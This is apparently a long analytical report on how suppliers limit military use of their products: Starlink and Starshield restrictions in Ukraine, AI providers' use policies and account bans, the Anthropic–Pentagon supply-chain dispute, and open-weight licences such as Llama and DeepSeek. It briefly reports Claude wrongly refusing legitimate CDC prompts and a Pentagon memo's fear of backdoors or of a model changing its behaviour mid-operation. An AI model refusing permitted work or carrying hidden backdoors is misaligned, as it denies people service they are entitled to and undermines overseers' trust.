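Russia's own satellites were poor substitutes for Starlink. Gazprom's Yamal satellites orbit much farther from Earth, which delays the signal. Their dishes are bulky, which helped Ukrainian forces find Russian command posts, and wind and snow can knock them out of position. Soldiers also complained of paying 6,000 roubles for 50 gigabytes.

In February the commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade told the BBC that Russia would probably need about six months to find an alternative. The Institute for the Study of War thought Russia would need at least six months to recreate even some of the effects of January's strikes. Russia's main hope was Rassvet, its own network of low-orbit satellites.

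The forecast was about right for the first signs of a replacement, but too short for a full one. On 6 November, nine months after the cut-off, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine* (2026) reported that the purpose was to make strike drones more accurate and harder to jam. Ukrainian specialists later found satellite equipment inside a Molniya, a type of drone that had carried Starlink terminals a year earlier. It is still unclear how many drones have it, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations*.

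Rassvet is still far from matching Starlink. In mid-November, the same Ukrainian intelligence agency said that none of Rassvet's 30 satellites had reached their planned orbits, and described problems with user terminals and foreign parts (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia's Starlink rival falls short*). A low-orbit satellite passes out of view within minutes, so 30 would leave long gaps in coverage. But Russia has since launched a third batch. Beskrestnov, now a presidential adviser, had said Ukraine had six months to develop ways to jam the network, and warned that time was running out (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*).

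Almost everything known about Rassvet's military use comes from Ukrainian officials, who want allies to take the threat seriously. Even so, the cut-off seems to have prevented Russia from steering large numbers of drones by satellite for at least several months. Russia continued to attack at long range during that time using other methods, such as mesh networks.

### The same limit on Ukrainian drones

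The whitelist took Starlink away from Russia's attack drones, but Ukraine's drones kept flying after February. Ukraine's terminals could use Starshield's protocols, which exempted them from the speed limit, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). From spring 2026, Ukraine used SpaceX's satellites to guide more and more of its attack drones, which hit thousands of Russian vehicles, supply routes and air defence systems, some of them hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

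In October these drones began losing their connections too. The dates and limits below come from Meduza and Silverman; a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026); Altman's *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (2026); and Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026).

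| Date in 2026 | Speed above which Ukrainian drones lost their connection |
|---|---|
| 14 October | 160 km/h |
| 15 October | 60–80 km/h by one account, 160 km/h by another |
| 24 October | No limit, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky |
| 12 November | About 160 km/h along the front and over occupied territory |
| 27 November | Limit still in force, but only over occupied territory |

The best available measurement of how such a restriction affects a drone campaign comes from the first day. Kuragina reports that Oko Gora, which counts strikes from public sources, recorded 71% fewer Ukrainian hits on Russian equipment that day than the average for the previous month. Bad weather or a delay in posting videos can also lower a single day's count. But Ukrainian commanders described heavy losses too, and one put the cost of the drones his unit lost on the first night at over $1 million.

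Slower drones are easier to shoot down. A member of the Ukrainian military told Myronyshena that by late November the limit had caused extremely high losses on some missions and forced others to be cancelled.

The limit also hampered Ukraine's defences. Zelensky said in ABC News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses* (2026) that operators lose contact with interceptor drones that exceed it, so the interceptors can no longer catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Musk had said that defensive use was allowed, but a speed limit applies to both an interceptor protecting a power station and a drone on its way to bomb a depot.

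### Who decides

Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the October limit. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. Musk said any limit on Starshield was a matter for the US military or the president. Altman notes that the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself had given the order.

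On 24 October Musk gave another explanation. He accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for offensive strikes, and said that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. Ukrainian officials disputed this in Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). Musk may have been right about some terminals, since most in Ukraine are commercial. But Ukraine's main complaint was about Starshield, which SpaceX built for military customers, so Starlink's civilian terms can't justify slowing Starshield down.

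When the limit returned in November, SpaceX denied any change and blamed "some kind of technical issue", according to Zelensky's account in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). It would be strange for a technical fault to affect drones only over Russian-held land. The Financial Times, as cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*, reported that senior Ukrainian officials suspected Washington of using the limit as pressure during talks with Russia. Their suspicion is plausible but unproven.

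The whitelist worked in February because SpaceX and the Ukrainian government wanted the same thing, and because SpaceX was willing to trust that government with the list. In a civil war, SpaceX would first have to decide which side was entitled to register terminals. By October, Ukraine depended on SpaceX and Washington, and it could not overrule either of them or even find out which had made the decision.

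Ukraine is developing its own satellites, but building an independent network would take years. Kuragina thinks the most realistic alternative is to combine several kinds of communication with drones that can do more by themselves. A drone that can find and attack its target without an operator doesn't need a connection, so no provider could stop it by cutting off service.

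## Use policies and account bans for hosted AI models

A hosted AI model, like a Starlink terminal, works only while its provider keeps serving it. The provider can also learn more about how its product is used than SpaceX can, because customers send it their requests in plain words. However, armed forces often run hosted models on systems where the provider can neither read the requests nor cut off the service, so these models can be harder to keep out of weapons than they might seem.

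### How a provider enforces its rules

A use policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. To enforce it, the provider has to notice a forbidden use, connect it to an account and act against that account.

Checks begin when a customer signs up. The provider usually gets an email address, payment details and an IP address that suggests the customer's country, and it may ask a business what it is building. These checks can stop someone who applies openly from a country the provider doesn't serve, but they are much less effective against someone who uses a bank card and a rented server from another country.

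Later checks apply to what the customer does. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude, the American company's AI model. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, so it declines some requests. Separate software looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy, which gives Anthropic grounds to act against those who break it. At most providers, staff can review a flagged account and then warn the customer or suspend the account.

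Screening requests for weapons work is hard because such requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider handles ten million requests a day and 100 of them concern weapons. Its software catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Reviewers then get about 10,090 alerts a day, fewer than 1% of which involve weapons. If the provider makes the software less sensitive, it will miss more weapons work. If it blocks every flagged request automatically, it will refuse about 10,000 harmless ones a day. Judging whole accounts instead of single requests should help, since someone building a weapon will probably ask about it more than once.

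Mistaken refusals affect governments too. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), presumably because questions about diseases can look like questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, but the Pentagon later used the incident against the company in court.

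### What a provider cannot see

Much of the work that goes into a weapon looks ordinary. A programmer who asks for code that keeps a moving object in the centre of a camera's picture may want to film a cyclist or steer a bomb, and the code can be the same. Skydio's athlete-tracking software was also put to military use. An engineer can split a project into requests that each look harmless, or send them from several accounts.

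Intermediaries also hide users from the developer. Many people reach a model through another company's software, which sends their requests under its own account. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

Anthropic has especially little control over its models on the Pentagon's own systems. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has monitoring software that gives each prompt a risk score, but the software can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't change a model or shut it down after delivering it. To update a model, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

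Claude Gov is therefore a hosted model only in a loose sense. After handover, Anthropic's control over it is closer to DJI's control over a Mavic at the front than to SpaceX's control over a Starlink terminal. The only technical limits left are those Anthropic trained into the model before delivery. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but only as a promise by the customer, and Anthropic cannot directly check whether the customer keeps it.

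### A rifle mount and a surveillance archive

In January 2025 OpenAI cut off an engineer who had connected its model to a motorised rifle mount. In videos that spread widely online, the engineer, who goes by STS 3D, tells ChatGPT where an attack is coming from, and the rifle turns and fires. OpenAI's policy forbade using its services to develop or use weapons. The company told the technology site Futurism that it had found the violation itself and had told the engineer to stop before journalists asked about it.

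That may well be true, but the engineer had made himself easy to find by publishing the evidence. A more discreet builder might have kept access much longer. OpenAI did not say whether he moved to another model. He would not have needed one as good as ChatGPT, since he used the model to turn spoken sentences into directions for the motors, and open-weight models can do that on a home computer.

Microsoft's case was much larger. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Sources from the unit said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. If so, hosting the recordings counts as arming in the wide sense, because they helped aim the weapons.

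On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, such as financial accounts, emails and internal documents, without reading the customer's data, which its privacy commitments protect.

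An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company admitted then that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Microsoft acted only after journalists, relying on leaks and sources inside the unit, had told it what to look for. A provider that promises not to read its customers' data will often depend on journalists and insiders to discover misuse.

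The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. If the sources were right, Microsoft's decision caused a hurried and probably expensive move but did not end the surveillance. Microsoft kept other business with Israel, including cybersecurity work.

### Looser promises

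Both companies acted under policies that still allowed a good deal of military work. OpenAI's policy once banned "military and warfare" uses. The company removed those words in January 2024, as The Intercept first reported, but kept its ban on using the service to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software.

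The example was defensive and had nothing to do with weapons, but OpenAI later went further. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms maker, to improve systems that defend against drones. A model that helps detect and respond to drones is part of a weapon system, even if shooting them down may be an excellent use of AI. OpenAI kept its weapons ban for ordinary customers but agreed to do this work with a partner it chose.

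Google's change was more explicit. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed those exclusions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it doesn't name any application it will refuse to build.

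In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Civilian customers still face stricter terms. When OpenAI revised its general policy in October 2025, it kept the ban on developing, buying or using weapons and required its own approval for national security work. As of late 2026, a hobbyist with a rifle mount is therefore under tighter rules than an army, because only the army can negotiate the provider's standard terms.

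### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was willing to do military work. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The policy for Pentagon users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lethal autonomous warfare could mean, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), that Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and then launches a strike.

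In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted to keep those two restrictions in the contract. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, exchanged emails and draft terms for three months.

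Amodei defended the limit on autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

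Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

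These threats contradict each other, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger. The threat to use the Act also shows that a developer's refusal may not be final, since Anthropic was prepared to lose the customer but might have had to serve it anyway.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. About an hour before the deadline the next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

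### The designation and the two lawsuits

A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier and stop contractors from using that supplier's products in work for the agency. Hegseth's formal decision, dated 3 March, relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. The laws look similar, but their definitions of a supply-chain risk differ in ways that mattered.

| | California case | Washington case |
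|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do, besides sabotage | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |

The main evidence for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or "backdoors". He also wrote that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

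Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found little evidence for these claims. The government had by then backed away from the idea of a backdoor, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The complaint about the operation rested on a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

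Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose such broad penalties.

At the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under the other law. The majority stressed that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. It also said the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. It rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions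 on regulating AI.

The most far-reaching part of the ruling concerns motive. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority replied that what counts is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply arranging or controlling something with skill. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception, and warned that a contractor could now be considered a risk just for being willing to enforce terms the Pentagon found too restrictive.

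Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, since "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage. But the majority had a point about uncertainty, because a model can pass every test and still refuse an unusual request in the field. At a hearing in the California case, government lawyers said that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

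That worry about opacity doesn't depend on Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, and neither can promise exactly how a model will respond in an untested situation. If opacity makes Claude a supply-chain risk, it would seem to make their models risks too. Anthropic differed in its contract, which it could not enforce by technical means on the Pentagon's systems.

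Both laws also require the government to conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the Pentagon could have stopped doing business with the company. This is probably Anthropic's best argument. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly. A stronger answer might be that cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products. But the Pentagon could have required its removal in those contractors' contracts without declaring Anthropic a security threat.

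On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the Washington designation stands until the court decides otherwise.

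The ban is narrower than Hegseth first announced. During the California case, the Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Under the government's reading, the California designation would have kept Claude itself out of certain military systems. But contractors could still have used it to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

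### Who should decide

The government's case begins with democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. Congress and the courts set the limits on what the military may do, and on this view a supplier should not add its own. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he does not think a vendor the military relies on should keep control over lawful uses.

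The practical argument is stronger, because a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could not run an air defence battery that way. But this was Michael's description of an offer to allow exceptions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

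Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to say what its product was not fit for and to refuse to sell it for those purposes. Makers of other equipment routinely do this. An aircraft company, for example, can tell an air force not to exceed a certain speed without making military decisions for it.

The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was about reliability and would disappear if Claude became reliable enough. It works less well for surveillance. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect too much, but he also thought the law was out of date, and in a January 2026 essay he called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". This is a political judgement, and it may be a good one, but Hegseth was right that a company was trying to restrict what the government could do within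 the law.

On the other hand, "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The executive branch usually decides for itself what the law allows in secret programmes, and the people under surveillance may never find out and so can't challenge it. A supplier that refuses to help provides an unreliable check, since its managers may change their minds or lose the contract. Congress could provide a stronger one by writing the two limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

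### Whether other suppliers took the work

Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide the Pentagon with AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he headed a rival company that had just lost a customer. Still, the timing shows how easily the Pentagon could find another supplier. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok were already due to join GenAI.mil.

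Replacing Claude took longer than signing a contract with another company. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that many systems depended on them. Anthropic's refusal therefore probably caused some delay and expense. It is much less likely to have prevented autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, because the Pentagon could ask other companies for the same capabilities on the terms it wanted.

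Anthropic also kept some government work. In April 2026 it gave government partners access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. The Pentagon nevertheless upheld the designation in early June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

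Other AI companies that keep such limits now risk losing the business of defence contractors, as well as their own Pentagon contracts. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If several leading companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had far fewer substitutes. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities.

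## Licence terms on open software and open-weight models

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, but it knew the Pentagon was its customer and had a contract with it. A developer that publishes software or model weights may never deal with its users. Apart from any refusals trained into a model, the developer's main control is then the licence, the legal terms on which it provides copies.

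### What a licence gives the developer

Someone who breaks a licence may face a claim for breach of contract or copyright infringement. In a contract claim, the developer argues that the user accepted the terms and then broke them. Users accept Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) by clicking a button or by using the model. A copyright claim is based on copying the work without permission. It doesn't depend on any agreement, so the developer can bring it against someone who never saw the terms.

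Copyright is usually the stronger claim because a court can order an infringer to stop. The normal remedy for a broken contract is money, and a company's loss is hard to measure when an army misuses a model the company gives away. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the author of free model-railway software could bring a copyright claim against a company that had ignored his licence conditions.

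A licence term that bans military use may not support a copyright claim. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute over software that played an online game automatically, the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. An army that lawfully downloads a model and then puts it to a banned use might have breached only a contract. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, because a training process sets them, not a person.

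Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaks it. The user must then delete the model, but Meta has no way to delete it for them. To enforce its terms, a developer has to know who broke them, find a court that can hear the case, and get an order that somebody will carry out.

### Llama and ChatBIT

Meta released a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 and has published several successors under the name Llama. The first licence, Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited use for "military purposes". Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* lists "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" among the prohibited uses. That seems to cover military use in the wide sense, but the words come under a heading about activities that risk death or injury, so a lawyer might argue that the policy allows an army to use the model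 for payroll.

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a military model that six Chinese researchers built from LLaMA. Two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects, which they had collected from the internet. They intended ChatBIT for conversation and question-answering about intelligence from public sources.

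The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought the work to wide attention. According to the report, the researchers wanted ChatBIT to help with operational decisions and hoped later to try it in strategic planning, simulated training and command.

The 90% figure that often comes up in discussions of ChatBIT describes Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that ChatBIT's researchers compared it with and that American university researchers had also made from LLaMA. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, writes that Vicuna allegedly reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance. This overstates what Vicuna's developers claimed. In March 2023, they said that it had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, in a test they called "fun and non-scientific".

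Zhang and colleagues measured a more modest result. ChatBIT beat Vicuna by between 1.6 and 3.2 points on four standard scores, which are based on how many words and phrases in an answer match a reference answer. Fine-tuning on military dialogues teaches a model military vocabulary, which might raise its scores a little even if its answers were no more accurate. Cheung gives an example where ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. But Vicuna was a weak model by 2024, and the published abstract mentions no direct comparison with GPT-4.

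Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of text, that most models learn from. This is a poor reason not to worry. ChatBIT's developers needed so few records because Meta had already trained LLaMA on about a trillion tokens and released the model.

The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. They described military use, or at least preparation for it, but not arming. Other Chinese work came closer to combat. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and Cheung reports that this raised the scores of their jamming strategies by roughly 25–31%. The test was a simulation, scored with the researchers' own reward formula.

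### Could Meta have sued?

ChatBIT was unusually easy to detect because its developers published their names, their employers and the model they had used. Meta usually has no way to find out about such uses. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company can't see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out. Meta has an email address for reporting violations, but outsiders can't report work that an army keeps secret.

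The strength of Meta's legal claim also depends on which version the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2, but they give its release date as February 2023, when the original LLaMA came out, and the researchers' abstract also names the original. The first licence allowed copying only for non-commercial research, so Meta could argue that copying the model for an army infringed copyright from the start. That would be a stronger claim than it would have under the later licences, where the military ban is one item on a long list of forbidden uses.

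Meta would then have to go to court, and its first licence sends disputes to courts in San Mateo County, California. The Academy of Military Science could ignore the summons or claim immunity as part of a foreign state. American law makes an exception to that immunity for commercial activity, but it is far from clear that military research using a free download counts as commercial.

Winning in a US court might gain Meta very little. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, a successful claimant can't seize a foreign state's military property, even if it is in the United States. Meta could ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, but that court would have to order its own country's army to delete a useful model at an American company's request. Someone would also have to check every computer that might hold a copy.

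Suing the universities or the individual researchers would be somewhat more promising, since they may travel or have dealings abroad. But it might discourage academics from publishing such work without discouraging them from doing it. Meta would then know less about what the Chinese army was doing with its models.

The first LLaMA licence explicitly gives no rights to third parties, so nobody but Meta could sue for breach of its military ban, not even a person harmed by a weapon that used LLaMA.

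Meta told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers", which seems fair in this case.

### Meta's exception for American defence

Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists 14 partner companies, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Some of the work was clerical, such as Oracle's summaries of aircraft maintenance documents. But Scale AI, which prepares data and models for government customers, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, a use much closer to combat than anything ChatBIT's developers had shown.

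Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that American models should become the world's standard before Chinese ones did, and that the United States and its allies should benefit. He did not mention ChatBIT. The announcement came a few days after the Reuters report, which may have influenced it, but Meta must have started planning earlier because 14 partnerships take longer than that to arrange.

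Meta's standard terms for Llama 4 still prohibited military use and warfare in 2025. But the ban on military use had become a requirement to ask Meta first, because organisations can write to the company to request permission for a prohibited use. Meta says it considers these requests case by case.

Before this change, the ban on military use had favoured China's military over America's, contrary to Meta's wishes. Chinese military researchers ignored it, while American agencies and contractors who respected it had to do without Llama or seek special permission. The exception removed that disadvantage for the Americans but did not stop anyone in China from using Llama.

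Meta has since moved further from such restrictions for at least one model. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on a laptop. The model's licence is Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). This standard open-source licence does not ban military use, so an army can fine-tune Muse Glimmer to write targeting reports without breaking it.

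Meta had previously published some models and kept others to itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, now presents open models as America's answer to Chinese ones, and that Meta promised to publish the weights of its most advanced model. On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it called the most capable open-weight model from the United States. Meta advertises in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model can run on Apple desktop computers, where no provider can close a user's account.

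### DeepSeek and the Chinese army

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, once had a stricter ban than Meta's. Under its October 2023 licence, users agreed not to use its models "for military use in any way" and had to impose the same restriction on anyone they passed a model to. Under the final clause, disputes would go to the courts where the company is based and be decided under Chinese law (DeepSeek, 2023). If DeepSeek sued a Chinese army institute, it would therefore not have to enforce a foreign judgment. But it would have to be willing to sue its own country's army, and a local judge would have to be willing to rule against the army, in a country whose policy of military-civil fusion encourages military use of civilian technology.

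DeepSeek applied these terms to its V2 and V3 models but not to R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on an open-source forum, pointed out the difference at the time. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets people do almost anything with the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. The MIT terms still applied in June 2026, when DeepSeek added a plain-language summary to the licence file, according to ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* (2026), an automated record of changes to companies' policies.

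In February 2025, the month after R1's release, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 km/h. Officials presented it as powered by DeepSeek. Nothing in the public record shows that DeepSeek dropped its ban so that the army could use its models, though the date might suggest it. Permissive terms also attract civilian developers, which is reason enough for a company trying to win users from larger rivals to adopt them.

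Later that year, Reuters' *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* described a review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. It contains very different kinds of evidence about DeepSeek.

| Evidence from 2025 | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tenders | A dozen notices from army bodies that indicated use of DeepSeek | Whether a supplier delivered anything |
| Patent filing | Beihang University's method for helping drone swarms target small, slow aircraft | Whether anyone built it |
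| Research claim | A system that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds | Whether the assessments were any good |
| Advertising | Norinco's P60 | What DeepSeek does in the vehicle, and whether army units use it |

None of this evidence shows that a weapon in service depends on DeepSeek. The tenders are probably the best evidence of demand, because an army body usually wants the products it requests. A patent requires only an idea, and universities have reasons to file patents that are unrelated to military use. The P60 vehicle exists, but "powered by DeepSeek", a fashionable claim in Chinese company press releases in early 2025, might mean anything from planning its missions to answering the crew's questions.

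Researchers at Xi'an Technological University made the research claim and said that human planners would have needed 48 hours for the same job. At that rate, the planners would spend 17 seconds on each scenario. No team could seriously consider a battle, with its terrain and troop positions, in that time, so either the scenarios were extremely simple or the comparison is meaningless.

Even so, the Chinese army's interest looks real. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report from the security company Recorded Future, concluded that the army and China's defence industry had very likely used both open and proprietary models, some of them foreign, to develop intelligence tools. It also judged that the army had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, not just issued tenders for it.

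A US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. If the official is right, the company would not want to enforce a military ban. But even without the company's support, the army could have downloaded R1 like everyone else.

DeepSeek's rise also weakened Meta's ban further. In 2024 Cheung described Llama as a preferred base for Chinese military AI. A year later the army had capable Chinese alternatives, including Alibaba's Qwen, which appeared in one of the tenders. By then, even a perfectly enforced Llama licence would probably have prevented very little, because the substitutes were free and in many ways better suited to work in Chinese.

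### Open-source software in Ukraine

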